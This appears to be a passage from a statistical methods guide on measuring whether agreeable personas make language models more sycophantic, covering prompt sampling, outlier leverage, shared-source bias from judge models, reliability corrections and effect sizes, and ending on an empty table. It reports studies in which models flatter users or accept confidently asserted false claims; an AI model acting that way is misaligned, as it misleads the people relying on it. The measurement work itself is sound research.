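All standard errors for "new prompts" assume that the prompts are a random sample from some population. Miller states this assumption, asking readers to imagine that the questions came from an infinite, unseen "super-population". One objection is that no such population exists, because researchers write their prompts by hand or have a language model write them. For the Gemini audit, Keough collected ten examples in each of seven categories and had Claude Opus 4.5 generate the rest of the 350 prompts. Nobody knows which population these prompts represent, and they are not a random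 sample of what users write.

One response is to limit the claim to the prompts in the study. This is sometimes appropriate. Wang mentions driving tests, where the authorities publish every question, so a learner has no reason to care about any others. But few readers of a sycophancy study are interested in its particular prompts. A paper that omits the prompt term from the standard error has to add "on these prompts" to conclusions such as "agreeable personas are more sycophantic", or leave them out.

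Researchers' prompts are not a random sample of real users' messages, but this does not justify leaving the variation between prompts out of the standard error when a claim goes beyond the prompts tested. The prompt term estimates how much the result would vary if the same people wrote another set of prompts by the same method. Real users' messages probably differ from the researchers' prompts in further ways, which adds error that no formula captures. For a claim about real users, a standard error that includes the variation between prompts is therefore still too small, and one that ignores it is even smaller.

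Researchers can define the population of prompts more clearly. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* lists a poorly defined population among the common pitfalls and asks researchers to publish every wording. They can also write down the rules for an eligible prompt before writing any, or have a second person write a new set by the same rules and check whether the correlation holds. If a language model expanded a few examples into hundreds of prompts, those generated from the same example may be near-copies. It is then better to cluster by example than by prompt, and Keough's 350 prompts could amount to as few as 70 independent ones.

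## Checking whether a few personas carry the correlation

Even if all 275 personas in a study are independent, a few that lie far from the rest can produce most of the correlation. The numerator of r is a sum over personas, and each persona adds the product of its deviations from the two mean scores. A persona five standard deviations below average on both scores therefore adds 25 times as much to the sum as a persona one standard deviation below on both.

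Leverage measures how strongly a point can pull the fitted line because of its position on the x-axis:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Leverage runs from 1/n, for a point at the mean of x, to 1, for a point that the fitted line has to pass through. A point with high leverage that is also far from the mean of y can determine r almost by itself. The statistician Francis Anscombe published an extreme case in 1973, as one of four small data sets with the same r. Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2013), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, reanalysed all four and found an r of 0.81 for each. In the fourth set, ten of the 11 points have the same x, and the other is far from them on both x and y. That point has a leverage of 1, because without it x would not vary and r would be undefined.

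A single persona rarely has this much influence in a larger study. Suppose the other personas show no correlation and one persona is 5 of their standard deviations above their mean on both scores. With ten personas in total, r would be 0.74. With 275, it would be 0.08, and the persona would have to be almost 17 standard deviations above the mean to bring r to 0.5. In a study of that size, a group of similar personas is a greater risk than a single one.

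### Thirty villains among 275 personas

In a hypothetical study, 30 of the 275 personas are villains. The villains average 5 within-group standard deviations lower than the other 245 on both agreeableness and sycophancy. If that standard deviation is 4 percentage points for sycophancy, the villains side with the user 20 points less often. Within each group, agreeableness and sycophancy are unrelated.

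The correlation across all 275 follows from a formula in Almeida-de-Macedo, Ransom and colleagues (2013), *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, a study of what happens when biologists pool gene measurements from many experiments. For two groups with equal spread and no correlation inside either, it reduces to

r = p(1 − p)D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²)

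where p is the share of villains and D is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, here the same on both scores. With p = 30/275, p(1 − p) is 0.0972. Multiplying by 25 gives 2.43, so r = 2.43 / 3.43 = 0.71.

The r of 0.71 between agreeableness and sycophancy reflects only that villains flatter less than everyone else. Villains are 11 percent of the personas but account for 89 percent of the sum of products. Among the other 245 personas, agreeableness does not help to predict sycophancy. Fisher's interval for this r, 0.64 to 0.76, therefore makes the evidence for a strong relationship look more solid than it is.

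Pooling groups can reverse the sign of a correlation, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested language models on a data set in which study hours and grades correlate at 0.63 across all students but at about −0.96 within every subgroup. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) describe a natural example in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*. People who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, yet each person becomes less accurate when hurrying. Similarly, a developer can't infer from a correlation across personas what would happen if they rewrote one persona to be more agreeable.

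### Comparing r with d

When a study reports both r and d for the same personas, readers can check without seeing the data whether the two are consistent. The check requires that d come from a median split, as it does in Shah and colleagues' study. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, describes the median split as a common way to turn a continuous score into two groups.

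Suppose agreeableness (x) and sycophancy (y) are bivariate normal, so their scatter plot forms a single elliptical cloud, densest in the middle. We rescale both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. The upper half of a normal distribution has a mean of √(2/π) = 0.798, and the lower half has a mean of −0.798.
2. The average y at any x is r times x, so the two halves have mean sycophancy scores of 0.798r and −0.798r. The difference is 1.596r.
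3. The total variance of y is 1. The difference between the halves accounts for (0.798r)² = 0.637r² of it, which leaves 1 − 0.637r² within the halves.
4. Dividing the difference by the square root of the variance within the halves gives

d = 1.596r / √(1 − 0.637r²)

For r = 0.71, this predicts a d of 1.37, but d in the villains case is 0.62, less than half of that. All 30 villains fall in the less agreeable half, along with about 107 ordinary personas. The villains lower that half's mean sycophancy by 1.09 standard deviations and raise its standard deviation from 1 to 2.3. The pooled standard deviation is 1.77, so d = 1.09 / 1.77 = 0.62.

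Shah and colleagues found the two strongest correlations in Llama and OLMo. The formula predicts a d of 1.92 for Llama and 1.86 for OLMo, but they report 1.117 and 1.282. The standard error of d with 275 personas is about 0.13, so sampling error probably doesn't explain gaps this large. The reported d is lower than predicted in eight of the nine models with a positive correlation. The exception is MiniCPM4, with a reported d of 0.49 and a predicted d of 0.36.

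These gaps are a reason to look at the scatter plot, because they show that the scores do not form an elliptical cloud. A gap doesn't mean the study is flawed, since a curved relationship, a skewed distribution or scores bunched at the bottom of the scale can all produce one.

Llama's less agreeable personas apparently sit close to zero sycophancy, while the more agreeable ones spread out above them. The interval printed for the more agreeable half implies a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Combined with the t-value, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 3 points for the less agreeable half, which has a mean of only 1 percent. In the villains case, by contrast, the less agreeable half has the larger spread. Llama's correlation could depend on a minority of very agreeable personas, or sycophancy could rise steadily once agreeableness passes some level. Shah and colleagues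 print a scatter plot for Llama and say that those for the other models are online.

Even when d matches the value the formula predicts from r, the correlation may come entirely from the gap between two groups of personas. With 85 villains instead of 30, lying 3.4 standard deviations below the rest instead of 5, r is again 0.71 and d is 1.37, almost exactly as the formula predicts. There is still no correlation within either group.

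### Two translation systems out of 22

The best-documented case of a few points accounting for most of a correlation comes from machine translation. Researchers there judge an automatic metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings, with each translation system as one point. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recalculated the correlations from a 2019 competition without the outliers, the systems whose human ratings were far from those of the others.

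| Languages | Metric | Systems | r, all systems | Outliers removed | r without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 22 | 0.97 | 2 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-1 | 22 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.92 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 22 | 0.92 | 2 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 11 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian to English | BLEU | 11 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 11 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.97 |

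BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. YiSi-1 compares their meanings, and YiSi-2 compares the translation's meaning with that of the original text. For English to German, YiSi-2's r of 0.92 with human ratings came almost entirely from the outliers. It correctly gave a very bad system a low score, but its scores for the 20 systems that weren't outliers were unrelated to the human ratings.

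Mathur and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD) to find outliers. They calculated how far each system's human rating lay from the median rating, then multiplied the median of those distances by 1.483, which makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. They removed any system whose rating was more than 2.5 MADs above or below the median.

The usual alternative, counting standard deviations from the mean, works badly because the outliers shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation. In the villains case, a cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations would catch only about 13 of the 30 villains, while the median rule would catch about 29. But the median rule fails if more than half of the personas have the same score, because the MAD is then zero. That could happen with sycophancy rates at the very bottom or top of the scale.

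Mathur and colleagues applied the rule only to the human ratings. If a system has an ordinary human rating but a strange metric score, the metric may have scored it wrongly, and removing the system would hide that error. Even under this rule, removing outliers can hide errors. In the Gujarati result, most metrics scored the outlier too high, so removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and made BLEU look better than it was. Mathur and colleagues say that reporting only the correlation without outliers is not ideal in such cases. A study of personas should likewise report r with and without the extreme personas.

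Deleting points also invalidates the ordinary significance test, because its standard error is wrong for the remaining data. In one of Pernet and colleagues' simulations, with ten unrelated pairs of scores, removing outliers with a common algorithm and then testing as usual gave a false positive 39 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. They recommend the skipped correlation, which removes outliers identified by considering both variables together and tests the result against a stricter critical value.

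Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees (2012), in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, found that the skipped correlation missed real relationships, produced too many false positives and, in one data set, discarded most of the points as outliers. Pernet and colleagues traced the false positives to a different rule for detecting outliers, and the false positive rate of their own version stayed near 5 percent. They agreed that the skipped correlation can miss real relationships when the data are normal. Because the results depend so much on the outlier rule, researchers should choose one before they see the correlation it produces.

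### The checks in order

The first check is a scatter plot, which Mathur and colleagues recommend because very different patterns can have the same r. In the villains case, it would show two separate round clouds rather than a linear trend. Colouring the points by persona type (villains, carers, salespeople and so on) helps when the clouds overlap. However, a plot can't show whether a weak trend inside a cloud is real, and readers may disagree about how many clouds there are.

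The next check is the correlation within persona types. The researcher subtracts each type's mean from both scores and correlates what is left. In the villains case the result is zero. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows how much difference this can make with real data. It tests whether a language model predicts a sentence better if its training data contained more copies of it. Nik Khah counted exact copies of 747 sentences from six novels in the training data of two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, then compared the difference in copies of each sentence with the difference in how well the two models predicted it. If copies help, the correlation should be negative.

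For the pair of models with about 7 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.94 with each novel as one point and −0.08 within novels. Nik Khah tested the within-novel correlation by shuffling the prediction scores within each novel 5,000 times, and only 1.6 percent of the shuffles gave a correlation as strong. Copies therefore seem to have a real but tiny effect within novels. The pattern between novels may arise because one model family predicts Melville's prose better than the other does, for reasons unrelated to copies. It could also come from memorisation of whole books, and six novels are too few to tell which. A pair with about 12 or 13 billion parameters gave −0.49 between novels and −0.07 within them.

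A correlation within types can also be too low when the types are narrow, because agreeableness then hardly varies within each type and noise hides a relationship that holds across the full range. The types need to be based on the persona descriptions, not the scores. Shah and colleagues did not label their personas by agreeableness, so someone would have to sort them into types, for example by occupation, without looking at the results.

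Researchers often leave out one persona at a time, but this misses cases where the correlation depends on a group of similar personas. Removing one typical villain only lowers r from 0.708 to 0.703, while removing all 30 lowers it to zero. Researchers should therefore leave out whole types as well as single personas. Even this can fail if the types are too narrow. If the villains are spread evenly over four types, such as asset strippers and corrupt officials, leaving out any one type only lowers r to 0.66.

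A rank correlation limits the influence of extreme scores. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and calculates r on the ranks, so a villain far below everyone else counts the same as one just below. In the villains case it is 0.29, much lower than the Pearson r of 0.71, but it is still significant (p < 0.0001) because the villains hold the bottom 30 ranks on both scores. Pernet and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with no true correlation and 10 percent of the points about 6 standard deviations away on both scores. Pearson r averaged 0.77, Spearman's correlation 0.27 and the skipped correlation 0.02. With 250 points, Spearman's test gave a false positive every time.

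For bivariate normal scores, Spearman's correlation equals (6/π) × arcsin(r/2), which is only slightly below Pearson's r. With Llama's r of 0.868, it would be 0.86, but Shah and colleagues report 0.58. For OLMo, it would be 0.84, but they report 0.69. A few extreme personas could produce these gaps, but so could bunching near zero, because ranking gives full weight to differences of a fraction of a percentage point among personas that hardly ever agree with the user.

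The last check is the bootstrap, but resampling individual personas does not help much. Nearly every resample of the villains case contains between 20 and 40 villains, so the interval would run from a little above 0.6 to a little below 0.8. Schwarzkopf and colleagues suggest comparing the bootstrap interval with the one from Fisher's formula. In an example with 17 points and an r of 0.49, Fisher's interval was 0.01 to 0.79 and the bootstrap interval was −0.19 to 0.87, a sign that outliers were distorting the result. In the villains case, few people would notice the difference, because the bootstrap interval is only slightly wider than Fisher's 0.64 to 0.76.

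Resampling whole persona types works better. If the villains are one of 12 types, about 35 percent of the resamples contain no villains and give an r near zero, so the 95 percent interval reaches zero. If the villains are spread over four of the 12 types, fewer than 1 percent of resamples lack them, and the interval excludes zero. With so few types, both intervals are only rough guides.

### Six tests on the same 275 points

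Shah and colleagues argue that the agreement among their six tests "strengthens confidence in our findings", but all six would also be significant in the villains case. The table gives approximate results, with one-sided p-values.

| Test | What it compares | Villains case | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Scores with scores | r = 0.71, t = 16.6 | <0.0001 |
| Regression | Slope of the line with zero | t = 16.6 | <0.0001 |
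| Spearman | Ranks with ranks | 0.29, t = 5.0 | <0.0001 |
| Welch's t-test | Mean sycophancy of the two halves | t = 5.1 | <0.0001 |
| Permutation | The same means, with shuffled group labels | Difference of 1.09 SD | <0.0001 |
| Mann-Whitney | Sycophancy ranks of the two halves | High half ahead in 61% of pairs | 0.001 |

The tests agree because they are versions of the same calculation. Lindeløv's 2019 online guide to common statistical tests shows that testing a Pearson correlation and testing the slope of a regression line give identical t- and p-values. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's on ranks, and the Mann-Whitney test is nearly a t-test on ranks. Shah and colleagues' tables show the overlap. For Qwen 3 0.6B, the one-sided p-value of the regression (0.466) is half the two-sided p-value of the correlation (0.931).

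The formula for the effective sample size of clustered replies can estimate the amount of overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to nine judge models that tended to make mistakes on the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges.

Shah and colleagues' six tests overlap more than that. If the two scores were normal and unrelated, the Pearson and t-test statistics would have a correlation of 0.80 across repeated studies. This correlation would be below 1 only because a split score doesn't correlate perfectly with the original, as the online chapter *Artificial Dichotomization* explains. The average correlation over all pairs of the six tests would be about 0.88, so the six would be equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.88), or about 1.1, independent tests.

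If the t-test and the permutation test give similar p-values, the result does not depend on the assumption that the difference in means is normally distributed. But all six tests treat the same 275 personas as independent and use the same prompts and scoring. A seventh test on the same data would share these weaknesses, but a new set of personas would provide a separate test.

### When extreme personas belong in the sample

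One objection is that extreme personas are legitimate data. Shah and colleagues aimed to cover the whole range, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Their printed examples include a pharmaceutical executive who defends soaring drug prices and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. People do ask chatbots to play villains and saints. If the claim is that sycophancy differs across the full range of characters, removing the extremes would test a different claim.

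Schwarzkopf and colleagues argue that brain researchers should judge each unusual observation on its merits and not leave the decision to a statistical rule. The same applies to excluding a persona, which means reading some of its replies first. A villain persona may score low because it contradicts the user in character, which is a real result. But if the model ignored the required format and the program counted the wrong keyword, the low score is a measurement error, which is a good reason to correct the score or exclude the persona.

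Even if the villains are kept, the correlation can still mislead. Someone who reads "more agreeable personas are more sycophantic" will expect a moderately agreeable persona to flatter more than a slightly agreeable one, which is false in the villains case. Comparing the slope of the fitted line with and without the least agreeable personas helps to distinguish a general trend from a difference between groups. Suppose agreeableness and sycophancy are bivariate normal with an r of 0.71, and the researcher removes the least agreeable 11 percent of personas. The correlation falls to 0.64 because the range is narrower, but the slope stays the same apart from sampling error. In the villains case, removing the 30 villains brings both the correlation and the slope to zero. The comparison is fair only if the researcher chooses which personas to remove by their agreeableness or description, because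 choosing them by their sycophancy would itself change the slope.

The size of r also depends on how many villains the researcher decided to write. With 30 villains among the 275 personas, r is 0.71. It would be 0.47 with 10 villains and 0.81 with 60. In all three cases the villains would side with the user 20 percentage points less often than the other personas, so the difference in percentage points describes the result better than r does.

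## Checking whether the two scores share a source

A correlation can hold within every group of personas and still come from the way the researchers measured the two scores. If one influence affects both scores, they correlate even when the traits behind them are unrelated. The size of that correlation is

r = √(a × b)

where a and b are the shares of variance that the influence accounts for in each score, and it pushes both scores the same way. An influence behind 40 percent of the variance in each score produces an r of 0.40 by itself. Psychologists call this common method variance.

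A shared influence affects a correlation across personas only if it varies from persona to persona. If a model leans towards "yes" equally under all 275 personas, the averages of both scores rise but r stays the same.

### A tendency to say yes

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If every item on a questionnaire describes an agreeable person, a persona that makes the model say yes more often will get a higher agreeableness score. It will also make the model agree with more users, which counts as sycophancy.

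Reverse-keyed items, which describe a disagreeable person, guard against a uniform tendency to say yes. A model that gives every item a 4 out of 5 gets 4 on the ordinary items and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones. The average is 3, the middle of the scale. Shah and colleagues used 20 items of each kind, so this tendency cancels out of their agreeableness score, though not completely if some ratings are already at the end of the scale.

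Correlating the ordinary and reversed items with sycophancy separately would show how much acquiescence there is. If agreeableness had no effect, but acquiescence accounted for a third of the variance in each set of items and half of the variance in sycophancy, the ordinary items would correlate with sycophancy at √(1/3 × 1/2) = 0.41, the reversed items at −0.41 and the total score at zero. Shah and colleagues report only the total, but acquiescence is an unlikely explanation for Llama's r of 0.87 because the questionnaire is balanced.

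Language models may not share the human habit of agreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five models in several wordings. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 3,394 questions in English. Given two neutral options, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the first 86 percent of the time. It accepted that option 67 percent of the time when asked "Do you agree?", 75 percent when asked "Don't you agree?" and 41 percent when asked "Do you disagree?".

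Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the results for the last wording do not fit that conclusion. If Llama had kept to its neutral answers, it would have said "no, I don't disagree" 86 percent of the time, but it did so only 41 percent of the time. A tendency to reject the statement fits better, and the other four models show the same pattern in English. On either reading, the models had no general habit of agreeing. Braun used no personas, so the results do not show whether some personas make a model say yes more than others.

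Shah and colleagues' prompt template also ends with "Don't you agree?" In Braun's English data, all five models agreed more with this wording than with "Do you agree?" The wording may have raised the sycophancy rates, but a rise that is the same for every persona doesn't change r.

### One judge for both scores

When the same judge model rates two qualities of a reply, its overall impression can affect both ratings. This is the halo effect, which psychologists first described in human raters. In Keough's audit of Gemini models, the judge rated sycophancy and untruthfulness in a single call, and the two ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.40.

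Flattering replies may contain more falsehoods, or the judge may have noticed the flattery and marked the reply down for accuracy too. Keough acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations, because the study had no answer key or fact check. The correlation also depends on only 6 percent of replies, or about 530, because the other 94 percent got the best possible rating for truthfulness.

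Human raters can have the same problem. Five people, including Keough and three relatives, rated 73 of the replies. Their ratings of sycophancy and of failure to refuse correlated at 0.71, while the judge's ratings of the same replies correlated at 0.07. The raters may have shown a strong halo effect, or they may have regarded giving in and flattering as the same thing. Their average sycophancy ratings also correlated at only 0.23 with the judge's, so who does the scoring matters a great deal.

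Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judge models score 2,377 student essays and measured halo as how strongly a judge's sub-scores for one essay still correlated after allowing for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the halo. A check with the same scoring instrument found no credible difference in halo between the judges and trained human raters, although a first comparison had suggested that the judges had at least as much.

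In Keough's published data, four judge models rated 1,200 of the replies on all the scales, so anyone can also correlate one judge's sycophancy ratings with another judge's untruthfulness ratings. If the correlation is much lower across judges than within them, halo probably explains part of the 0.40. Disagreement between judges also lowers the correlation across them, so the comparison should allow for noise. It would also miss any bias that the judges share. For example, longer replies got slightly higher sycophancy ratings (a correlation of 0.18), and if judges also find long replies less truthful, the two ratings will correlate even when they come from different judges.

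Shah and colleagues did not use a judge model, but their two scores still share a source because the model that played each persona also rated that persona's agreeableness. If Llama interprets a blunt surgeon as hostile, it will probably rate the surgeon as disagreeable and also argue with users when it plays the part. The correlation then reflects Llama's interpretation of the persona, which may differ from a human reader's. All 13 models rated the same 275 personas, so researchers can address this without new data by correlating Llama's sycophancy with the average agreeableness ratings from the other 12 models.

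### Persona text that describes the outcome

If a persona's description already states how the character responds to other people's claims, a correlation between persona and behaviour shows that the model followed its instructions.

In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models six short personas and tested them with false claims that a user asserted confidently. Five personas each expressed one broad personality trait. The sixth, the Skeptic, was told not to accept claims at face value and to look for weaknesses in arguments. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the Skeptic lowered the share of false claims the model accepted from 30 to 5 percent. The Skeptic's instructions were about accepting claims, which is also what the study measured.

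Zhang and colleagues also gave Nova Lite a short personality questionnaire under each persona. Their results show how one such persona can create a correlation.

| Condition | Agreeableness (1 to 5) | False claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.0 | 30 |
| High openness | 4.0 | 45 |
| High conscientiousness | 3.0 | 40 |
| High extraversion | 4.0 | 50 |
| High agreeableness | 5.0 | 35 |
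| High neuroticism | 3.5 | 45 |
| Skeptic | 1.0 | 5 |

Across all seven conditions, r is 0.72, but without the Skeptic it is −0.29. Neither number is good evidence about agreeableness, since there are so few conditions and each percentage comes from only 20 claims. The agreeable persona's 5-point increase over no persona is one extra claim. Even the Skeptic's effect is less certain than the published p-value of 0.046 suggests, because that value is one-sided and the two-sided value is 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 15 percent of the claims with or without the Skeptic.

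Shah and colleagues' design is better protected against the two scores sharing a source. Their six printed examples describe jobs and convictions, not how the character treats someone who asks for agreement. But the researchers say the full descriptions also cover personality and communication style, and a model playing one of their "confrontational critics" has more or less been told to disagree. The printed examples are all under 30 words, while the stated minimum is 50, so they may leave out the relevant parts.

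The questionnaire overlaps with the outcome too. Ten of its 40 items measure cooperation, which Shah and colleagues define as a preference for avoiding conflict, and agreeing with a user who asks for agreement avoids conflict. Recalculating r with only the altruism and sympathy items would remove most of this overlap. Someone who has not seen the results could also mark every persona description that mentions arguing, agreeing or pleasing people, and recalculate r without those personas.

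The overlap may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether a certain system prompt makes a chatbot flatter its users, even if the prompt works by asking for flattery. It does matter for the broader claim that agreeableness itself leads to sycophancy, because that claim should also hold for personas whose descriptions never mention how they respond to disagreement. Lin warns about the same confusion in questionnaires. Asking a model to describe how a very conscientious person would organise a week mainly measures whether it can follow the request.

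### Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

Even without a shared source, a questionnaire score may have little to do with what a model does. Researchers have studied both self-reports, in which a model describes itself under its default instructions, and persona scores, which describe a character the model has been told to play. A model may have no stable personality of its own and still play agreeable and disagreeable characters differently, so a null result for self-reports does not refute a correlation across personas.

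Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured both self-reports and behaviour. They gave 12 models two questionnaires, one on the five broad personality traits and one on self-regulation, then tested the models' risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. The sycophancy test used moral dilemmas with no right answer. The model first answered alone, then saw the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion, and the score recorded whether it switched. They repeated each measurement 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and behaviour were significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction known from research on people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

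Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the default one, using three ways of writing the persona, and tried to predict from a score which persona the model had been given. Self-reported agreeableness predicted the persona very well, with logistic regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 per standard deviation. Sycophancy predicted it poorly, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32. If the scores were normally distributed, 0.32 would correspond to a d of roughly 0.3. So at least one way of writing the persona had a small effect, and the others had little or none.

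This second experiment is closer to Shah and colleagues' study, but Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with no special persona, while Shah and colleagues' correlation compares many personas with each other. Both studies could be right, since Llama's agreeable personas were more sycophantic than its disagreeable ones but less sycophantic than its default.

Self-reports also change with the details of the test. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected over two million answers to personality questionnaires from more than 20 open models. They put the questions in 250 random orders and reworded each one in 100 ways. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale, and smaller models varied more. Asking models to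 reason before answering usually increased the variation.

An error of 0.3 per item is large for a single question but not necessarily for an average of 40. If the errors were independent, the error in the average would be only 0.3 / √40 = 0.05. That would hardly matter, since Llama's agreeableness scores for the 275 personas have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the five-point scale. If the errors all went in the same direction for a given persona, averaging would not reduce them, and they would make up about 14 percent of the variance. Question order is probably not a problem for Shah and colleagues, because their query count implies that they asked each item separately. Wording could be a problem, because they used only one wording per item.

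A more basic question is whether the items measure a single trait. Factor analysis can help check this by grouping items whose answers rise and fall together. On a sound questionnaire, these groups match the intended traits. Lin summarises research in which models' answers instead grouped by scoring direction, with ordinary items in one group and reversed items in another. Lin also cites research in which models endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Lin adds that such failures may mean that the questionnaire is unsuitable for language models, not that the models lack consistent traits.

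On a balanced questionnaire, contradictory answers of this kind put every persona near the middle of the scale. Four of Shah and colleagues' models show that pattern. The agreeableness scores of Qwen 3 0.6B, SmolLM3, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B average between 0.44 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 in the other nine models. Three of these four are also among the four models without a positive correlation. In those three, the questionnaire may not have distinguished agreeable personas from disagreeable ones. Readers cannot check this because Shah and colleagues report no factor analysis or reliability for any model.

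### Noise and Spearman's correction

Random error has the opposite effect to a shared source. It adds variance to the denominator of r but nothing to the numerator, which pulls r towards zero. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error, so a score with a reliability of 0.80 is 20 percent noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman's correction estimates what r would be without the noise:

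corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose a study finds an r of 0.40 across 275 personas, and the reliability is 0.80 for the questionnaire and 0.70 for the sycophancy score. The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.40 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53. A reliability of 0.70 is realistic for a judge model. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.87 for ratings of the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of conversations.

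With low reliabilities, the correction becomes useless. The table applies it to the same r of 0.40, whose uncorrected interval is 0.30 to 0.49.

| Reliability of x | Reliability of y | Corrected r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.40 to 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.91 to 1.53 |

The value in the last row is impossible, since no correlation can exceed 1. Even in the third row, a moderate correlation becomes a very strong one, mostly because it is divided by a small number. The reliabilities are also estimates, but the intervals treat them as exact, so the true uncertainty is greater.

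The correction for noise assumes the errors in the two scores are unrelated. It divides r by a number below 1, so if a halo effect has already inflated r, the correction inflates it further. Researchers therefore need to rule out a shared source before applying it.

Researchers also have to choose the right kind of reliability. With greedy decoding, the reliability across repeated runs would be close to 1, so the correction would change almost nothing. Lin recommends also testing reworded versions of the same items. A judge model's agreement with itself is not enough either. In Keough's study, the judge's three votes on a reply were unanimous about 98 percent of the time, yet its sycophancy ratings correlated at only 0.23 with those of human raters.

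The formula also implies that if errors are unrelated, r cannot exceed √(reliability of x × reliability of y), apart from sampling error. Llama's r of 0.868 therefore implies that each score has a reliability of at least about 0.75. The objection that personality questionnaires are too noisy for language models does not apply to Llama's ratings of these personas, unless both scores contain the same error. It could well apply to SmolLM3, whose r of 0.42 may be too low because its agreeableness scores vary so little. Noise can't explain the negative correlations in Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B, because it weakens a correlation without reversing it.

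### Remedies

Reverse-keyed items work for prompts as well as for questionnaires. In Shah and colleagues' test, "agree" is always the answer that pleases the user. Researchers could add prompts in which the user rejects a claim and the model has to say whether it agrees with the claim, so that "disagree" pleases the user. Using both kinds of prompt would distinguish a sycophantic persona, which sides with the user on both, from one that answers "agree" regardless of the user's view.

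If judge models have to score both traits, researchers can use a different model for each. A simpler option is to use the same model but score each trait in a separate call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests to avoid halo effects. The sycophancy judge should see the reply without the persona description, because describing a character as kind may bias the judge towards rating the reply as flattering.

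Studies that score replies against an answer key don't need a judge. Zhang and colleagues used claims known to be false, so agreeing with the user is an error. For opinions, independent human raters can score a random sample of replies, as long as one group rates the personas and another rates the replies.

The last remedy is to measure something that agreeableness should not affect. Shah and colleagues measured only agreeableness, so their results cannot show whether extraversion or openness would predict sycophancy equally well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Nova Lite, the extraverted persona raised sycophancy by 20 points, four times as much as the agreeable one, but 20 claims per persona are too few to establish which persona raises it more.

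The control can also be a behaviour, such as agreeing that a plainly neutral sentence is written in English. Suppose agreeableness correlates at 0.50 with sycophancy and at 0.45 with this control, and sycophancy and the control correlate at 0.60. The partial correlation, which removes what the control shares with both scores, is

(0.50 − 0.45 × 0.60) / √( (1 − 0.45²) × (1 − 0.60²) ) = 0.23 / 0.71 = 0.32

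So a good part of the original correlation of 0.50 came from something other than a link between agreeableness and sycophancy. If the control is a noisy measure of yes-saying, the partial correlation removes too little of its effect, and 0.32 may still be too high.

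## Choosing the denominator of Cohen's d

Random noise lowers d as well as r, because it widens the standard deviation in the denominator. Averaging each persona's replies over more prompts reduces this noise, so d grows even though the difference between the two means stays the same. Researchers can also get a larger d by dividing by a different standard deviation, again without any change in the models' behaviour.

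### Ten percentage points, many values of d

Suppose a researcher adds a line about being supportive to every persona's system prompt, and the average sycophancy rate rises from 50 to 60 percent. Each persona has its own random set of prompts and answers them once without the line and once with it. Each reply is scored 1 if it sides with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The standard deviations are 0.05 between personas, 0.20 between prompts and 0.45 for everything else, as in the invented study used earlier to plan sample sizes.

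If the researcher treats each reply as an observation, the variance is 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.45² = 0.245. Its square root is 0.495, so d = 0.10 / 0.495 = 0.20. If the researcher first averages each persona's replies to k prompts, the averages still differ because personas differ, but the rest of the variation shrinks:

SD of persona averages = √( 0.05² + (0.20² + 0.45²)/k )

With 18 prompts per persona this is 0.126, and d is 0.79. With 150 prompts it is 0.064, and d is 1.56.

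| Prompts per persona | Rise in sycophancy | d, single replies | d, persona averages | d, paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
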